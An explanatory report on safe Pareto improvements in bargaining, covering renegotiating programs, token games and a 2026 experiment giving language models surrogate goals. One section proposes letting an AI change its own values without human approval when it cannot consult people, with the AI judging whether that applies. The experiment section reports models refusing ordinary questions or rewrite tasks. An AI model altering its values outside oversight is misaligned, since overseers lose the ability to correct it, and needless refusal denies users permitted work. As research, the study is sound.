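Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions about the representatives:

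- They never play a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action from a game does not change how they play the rest.
- Once all dominated actions are gone, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if relabelling the actions and changing the units and zero points of the utilities turns one into the other.

In the Demand Game, the first assumption removes the options without an army. The second matches each of the four remaining outcomes with one in the new game. The countries do better under the new outcome in one pair and equally well in the other three.

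The parliaments can make this comparison without assigning probabilities. If they agreed on how the commissions were likely to play, they could choose a lottery over peaceful outcomes that gave both countries a higher average. But if each parliament is confident that the other side will yield, each expects 2, and no outcome in the table is worth more than 2 to the two countries combined, so they could not agree on any lottery. Both could still accept the new instructions.

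Requiring an improvement to be safe can rule out agreements that would raise both players' expected payoffs. Suppose two representatives are equally likely to reach (4, 0) and (0, 4), so each player expects 2, and the players could agree on (3, 3) instead. Both would gain on average, but whichever player would have received 4 would lose 1. The agreement is therefore not an SPI, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no SPI can give both players an average of 3 in such a game.

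Both assumptions are questionable. People often coordinate on an option because of its name or history, so they might not treat a mock war like a real one even if the payoffs matched. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that this assumption covers only games where such context does not matter. They also acknowledge that removing dominated actions becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments or play repeatedly. This is a serious restriction for the AI systems discussed earlier, because their ability to bind themselves creates the danger of a commitment race.

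Some SPIs require only one player to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players each deploy a robot. Robot 1 can steal from a shared resource and robot 2 can guard it, while each also chooses which of two projects to work on. Stealing always benefits player 1, so robot 2 guards the resource, which slows both robots down. Player 1 can forbid its robot to steal and tell it to value each combination of projects as it would if robot 1 were stealing and robot 2 were guarding. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard, and the robots choose projects as before. Payoffs of (2, 4) become (3, 5), for example, and (4, 2) becomes (5, 3).

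Oesterheld and Conitzer explain why player 1 might choose an SPI even if it is the only player who can commit. It could instead commit to its own favourite project and leave player 2 to adapt, but player 2 may be determined to resist any commitment that leaves it worse off, perhaps out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation. An SPI doesn't leave player 2 worse off, so player 2 has no such reason to resist it.

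Finding an SPI can be difficult. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one that follows from the two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding one requires matching every outcome that remains after removing dominated actions with an outcome that is at least as good for everyone, and the number of possible matchings grows very quickly. The search is manageable when only a few actions remain, as in the Demand Game.

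In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the difficulty comes from the number of possible new games. Given a finite list of games and the same two assumptions, a computer can quickly work out which games are safe improvements on others.

### Promises that others can check

The Demand Game requires each country to know what the other's commission is really trying to achieve. Some software may be that transparent, but this is hard to imagine when people make the decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) therefore look for SPIs that use only promises whose breach others could detect by watching the game.

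The simplest kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a promise not to take certain actions. For instance, a lawyer negotiating with a layman might publicly promise not to hide loopholes in the contract. The layman then no longer has to insist on a short, inflexible contract, and both can do better. Deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is again NP-complete.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose token games, in which the players write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have promised to follow each combination of moves with a particular course of action, which may include a lottery.

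In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by announcing it or by sending its navy. The table shows the payoffs when the countries make these claims directly, then the payoffs from the token game.

| | Country 2 announces | Country 2 sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 announces | 2, 2 → 3.2, 3.2 | 0, 5 → 2, 5 |
| Country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 → 5, 2 | −10, −10 → −4, −4 |

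Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the structure of the game is unchanged, and no country does worse in any cell. The countries can achieve the better payoffs because they have options they would never choose by default, such as claiming the whole seaway. If one country claims it with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1. If they draw lots so that country 1 gets the better role two-thirds of the time, they average 5 and 2.

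The countries play the token game for their own real payoffs, so neither has to prove that its representative has unusual goals. But this means they must still have reason to fear a clash. If both write down "navy", they toss a coin between joint control and war, so they still go to war half the time. They cannot make a clash milder and keep the payoffs in proportion, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. The Demand Game can eliminate war because the commissions respond to payoffs that are not real.

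Token SPIs are at least easy to find. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether one exists, provided the players can use lotteries.

### Payments, burned utility and outside bettors

Plain token games don't help with a simple game of Chicken, where neither action is dominated and the players have no unused options. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) later gave the players three more abilities.

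One option is to burn utility, which means deliberately making oneself worse off. This can help when every way of improving one player's payoff would also raise the other's and so distort the structure of the game, because the other player can burn the excess. But in two-player games with no plain token SPI, burning utility can only produce an SPI that benefits one of the players.

Payments between the players help more. Suppose a crash in Chicken gives (−9, −9) and swerving together gives (3, 3). If only player 2 swerves, the payoffs are (6, 1), and if only player 1 swerves, they are (1, 5). With payments, the players can raise player 1's payoff from −9 to −6 in a crash, from 1 to 2 when only player 1 swerves, and from 3 to 3.6 when both swerve, without changing player 2's payoffs.

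If daring alone is worth 5 to either player, payments no longer suffice, because every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total and there is no surplus to share. The players can then sell a security, a contract that pays its holder 24 if both write down "dare" in the token game. If both do, they choose an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing and pay the holder 24. This leaves each player with −9, the same as in a crash, but the holder receives the value that a crash would have destroyed.

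In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6, so both dare with probability 1/36 and the security is worth 2/3. Without the scheme, the players' expected total is 16/3. If a buyer pays the full 2/3, it rises to 6, the highest total possible in the game. The players gain from any positive price and don't need to agree on how likely a clash is. The buyer must estimate that likelihood and takes an ordinary gamble in buying the security.

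The scheme depends on the buyer being unable to influence the game, since the buyer profits from a clash. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, and they keep the price hidden until they have played so that it does not affect their choices. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that players can transfer utility without loss or limit. That assumption would be hard to satisfy in a conflict over survival, because a party may own nothing worth as much as what it stands to lose.

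### How often safe improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods other than outside bettors on 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1 and removed the dominated actions.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where only one player can gain | Games where the players must bargain over SPIs | Share of its best gain a player gets under the other's favourite SPI |
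|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Giving representatives different utilities | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 46% |
| Plain token games | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 15% |
| Token games with burned utility | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 14% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% | 9% |

The last column covers only the games in which the players have to bargain.

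SPIs are about five times as common with payments as with plain token games, but in most of the additional cases only one player can gain. SPIs that benefit both players exist in about 13% of games with payments and 8% without.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often SPIs would be available in real conflicts, because real payoffs are not random. Parties to a dispute might also create the harmless alternatives that an SPI needs, as an agent does when it adopts a surrogate goal. The comparison between methods is more informative, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar pattern when they drew payoffs from a normal distribution.

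### Choosing among safe improvements

The Demand Game has only one SPI worth considering. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine adding another unarmed way to demand the desert, with the rule that Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if both countries use that option. This creates a second SPI, which is better for Aliceland and worse for Bobbesia than the first. Both SPIs avoid war, but the parliaments now have to agree on which to use. If they fail to agree, they play the original game and risk war.

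Choosing an SPI is therefore itself a bargaining problem, with the original game as its disagreement point. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can avoid this bargaining by accepting whichever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. A player who yields in this way usually still does better than in the original game, whereas yielding in Chicken means taking the worse side of the deal.

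How much better depends on the method, as the last column of the table shows. When representatives receive different utilities, the players seldom have to bargain over SPIs, and a player who accepts the other's favourite still gets 46% of its own best gain on average. With payments, they have to bargain much more often, and a player who accepts the other's favourite gets only 9%, because the other can use the payments to take nearly all of the benefit. If the players used the Nash bargaining solution to choose an SPI, they would get an average of 82% of their best gain with different utilities and 62% with payments.

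Sauerberg and Oesterheld calculated these shares by assuming that all outcomes left after removing dominated actions were equally likely, and that both players knew what each SPI was worth to the other. In practice, an SPI that mainly softens a clash is worth more to a player who thinks a clash is likely. Players may disagree about how likely a clash is, and a player who wants a different SPI has a reason to misstate its beliefs. Players can compare an SPI with the original game without using probabilities, but they often need probabilities to compare one SPI with another.

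## Whether agents would adopt these arrangements: theory and tests with language models

The parties have to choose a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) beforehand, and one of them may expect to do worse under an arrangement that is better for everyone in hindsight. An agent might refuse an SPI because it expects the other side to bargain harder once breakdown is less harmful. It might also hold out for an SPI that suits it better.

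Caspar Oesterheld has pointed out a further gap in the justification, which the Center on Long-Term Risk restates in its April 2026 research agenda. An SPI beats the default way of playing, but this does not show that it beats the agents' other options. In the Demand Game, for example, Aliceland could commit publicly to raising an army and demanding the desert. If Bobbesia gave way, Aliceland would get 2, twice its average payoff from the SPI in the mixed equilibrium. The proof that the SPI is safe does not cover this option, because it compares the SPI only with what the commissions would otherwise have done.

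### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to close the gap by not assuming a fixed default. They let each player start from any program and ask whether it would want to add a willingness to renegotiate. Each player has probabilistic beliefs about the others' programs and submits the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, so bargaining can still fail.

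In the Scheduling Game, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for the people they work for. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never gives way. The best reply is a program that never gives way. If both players reason like this, player 1 insists on slot 1, player 2 insists on slot 2, and both get 0.

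A renegotiation program adds a few steps to a default program:

1. It reads the other player's program. If that is not a renegotiation program, it runs its own default against it and stops.
2. Otherwise, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It compares the improvements that the two players propose for that outcome. An improvement must leave both players at least as well off.
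4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in the improved outcome. If they do not, it does what its default would have done.

If both players propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, both programs switch to slot 3 and each player gets 1.

The improved outcome can still involve conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, each attempts a takeover and the device is not used.

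Provided the other side does not punish it for adding these steps, a player expects to do at least as well with them as without them, whatever probabilities it assigns to the other side's programs. If the other program does not renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the outcome is the same as without the steps. If the proposals match, the outcome is at least as good for both. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this result to address Oesterheld's gap, since an agent that would rather make an unconditional demand can use that demand as its default and still add the steps.

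### A guaranteed minimum

The players still have to propose exactly the same improvement, which brings back the problem of choosing among SPIs. If player 1 proposes slot 1 and player 2 proposes slot 2, they end up with 0 again.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore describe a second kind of program, which announces a whole set of acceptable outcomes that can depend on the other player's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players a minimum payoff if both use one. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff from these outcomes is 1, so both are guaranteed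 at least 1 instead of 0.

Suppose the players would otherwise end up at (0, 0). Player 1 can add to its set the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 1. Player 2 could already get 1 by conceding slot 1, so the offer gives it no reason to hold out. If player 2 makes the corresponding offer, the two sets overlap at (1, 1), even if the players disagree about what is fair.

The offer has to depend on the other player's program. If player 1 always accepted (1, 1), it could lose a better deal with an opponent that would have settled for (1.5, 0.9), because the rule might pick (1, 1) instead. Player 1 therefore adds only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one they would otherwise have reached.

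The players also need a shared rule for picking from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule does not create another bargaining problem, because players can adjust their sets to reach the same outcome under any rule. They compare choosing the rule to agreeing on a programming language.

In the earlier example of dividing 10, an agent's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing. The guarantee would move the disagreement point from (−5, −7) to (0, 0), so the pair's combined loss from failing to agree would fall from 22 to 10. In the earlier game of Chicken, each player's worst efficient outcome is to yield alone, which is worth −1. Two players who would otherwise crash for certain could get an expected payoff of −1 each from a lottery with a 10% chance of a crash and a 90% chance that both yield.

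DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general, even if the players renegotiate over many rounds and improve on the outcome each time. Each player may concede as little as possible because it expects the other to keep conceding until the other offers almost everything. In the Scheduling Game, they could end up with payoffs barely above (1, 1), although tossing a coin to choose between slots 1 and 2 would give each an average of 2.

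### What the guarantee assumes

The results assume that the programs can read each other's code exactly, that the players know each other's payoffs, and that a player chooses to renegotiate when it expects to do equally well either way.

The assumption about punishment is harder to assess. Each player must be certain that a program that does not renegotiate will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default inside it. This could fail in the Scheduling Game, where one program gives way only if the opponent's code is exactly "always slot 1". Adding renegotiation changes that code, so the program would not give way. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible, because renegotiation changes nothing for an opponent that does not take part.

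For the set-based programs, players must also be certain that the other side will not respond to a more generous set by withdrawing outcomes they wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests this might hold because an agent can offer a fallback only to opponents that do not bargain harder against users of SPIs. An opponent that bargained harder would then lose the fallback that made harder bargaining attractive.

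That argument holds only if the opponent pays attention to the exact terms of the offer. The center notes that agents may prefer to react only to broad facts, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, for fear that responding to details would make them exploitable. It also sees a flaw in the set-based program. Because the program extends the fallback to any opponent running the same kind of program, however aggressively, such an opponent has little to lose by demanding more. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the center has not yet confirmed this formally.

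The argument also assumes that the players submit their programs independently, which rules out a commitment race because neither can announce a commitment first and make the other adapt. The center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not need this assumption, but says it still has to check. Without that result, the guarantee does not apply to the commitment races that worried Kokotajlo.

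### Cheaper breakdown, higher demands

An SPI can also change what the parties demand before it takes effect. Under the SPI in the Demand Game, each country gets a payoff of 1 if both demand the desert. A parliament that considers only its country's real payoffs would therefore want its commission to demand the desert every time. Its country would get 1 instead of 0 if the other side also demanded the desert, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side refrained.

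Suppose Aliceland appoints a commission that never backs down. Bobbesia's commission still treats a clash as a war, so it refrains. Bobbesia then gets 0 instead of the 0.75 it would average in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. If Bobbesia expects this, it will reject the SPI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured. It proposes two conditions that an agent might have to meet before others would accept an SPI with it:

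- **Participation independence:** The agent demands the same as it would if the other side did not take part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** The agent demands the same as it would if it had known, before setting its demands, that the other side would not take part.

An agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. This agent meets the first condition but not the second. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, the first condition holds automatically because the players choose their programs independently and renegotiation leaves their original demands unchanged. Together with the assumptions about punishment, this is enough to make the players willing to use SPIs.

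The case for the second condition is less settled. If an agent raises its demands because it expects to use SPIs, it becomes more likely to clash with agents that do not use them, and the SPI cannot soften those clashes. An agent that meets the second condition does not add to this risk. But the condition is hard to meet, since it could apply to decisions made long before any negotiation. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years and, knowing that it will have a surrogate goal, trains their AI systems differently in the meantime.

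The order of decisions therefore matters. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands has something to lose from threats against that goal. If it sets its demands first, it can be reckless, because the threats will later target a goal it does not yet have.

### Ruling SPIs out by accident

The center worries that AI systems or their developers could make SPIs impossible before anyone has considered them. A hasty commitment to an unconditional demand, as in the earlier 60% example, might prevent renegotiation. A sensible safety rule could have a similar effect. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

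The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people. It expects this to add very little risk of misalignment, though the AI would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied.

The center expects that AI systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs by default. But it worries that people or less capable systems might make mistakes before then, and that general progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. In April 2026 it reported an informal impression that the models then available were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial background material. This is weak evidence about later models. Trying to keep SPIs available could also backfire, for instance by delaying commitments that would have supported them.

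### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a more basic requirement, that a language model can treat a threat to a surrogate goal like an ordinary threat. They gave models the surrogate goal of preventing other agents from burning their own money. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were all old by the time the paper appeared.

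The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario has an ordinary version and a surrogate version of the same threat, and both would hurt the threatener equally if carried out. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money.

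At first, some models hardly ever gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote instructions telling the models when to give in and when to refuse. The experiment shows how well a model can match its responses under those instructions, but gives little indication of how it would handle threats without them.

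They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the ordinary ones.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** A program gives the model three separate tasks. The model first checks for a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version.
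- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator:** The program follows the same three steps, but uses a model with special training for the rewriting.

Separating the tasks matters because a model that knows nobody will really suffer might be less willing to give in. In the scaffolded version, the model that makes the final decision sees only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it must respond as it normally would.

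To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and calculated the difference between how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat and how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The score is the average of the squared differences, corrected for random variation between samples. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of roughly 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, with three-step scaffolding a close second and prompting far behind. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so Oesterheld and colleagues had its scaffolding results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. This makes the small gap between the two leading methods hard to interpret, but the advantage of both over prompting is clearer. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked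 better than fine-tuning it on those of the more capable GPT-4.

A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. An agent with the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned, for example, should not campaign against art installations in which people burn banknotes. To check for broader effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but faced no threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the models' choices.

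| Method | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning before the answer | slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | over 10% |

Scaffolding and fine-tuning also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, but prompting altered them considerably. Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus's scores much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not hurt GPT-4's. Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding.

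These results concern only the target of a threat. The researchers wrote the threats in advance, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threat. Scaffolding could make the goal harder to verify. It barely changes how the model behaves in other situations, so a threatener would probably have to inspect the program itself. The experiment's version of the goal also makes both threats equally attractive, so even a threatener that believed in it would have no reason to switch.

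The models could only give in or refuse, while a real target might have other ways to respond. For example, it could answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one, but there is no obvious similar response to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

They also chose the surrogate goal for the models, so the tests don't show whether a model would adopt one itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend SPIs when these are clearly advisable, and whether they endorse commitments that would rule SPIs out. It intends to start with conversations, then test negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. It expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how much the results will show about future systems.
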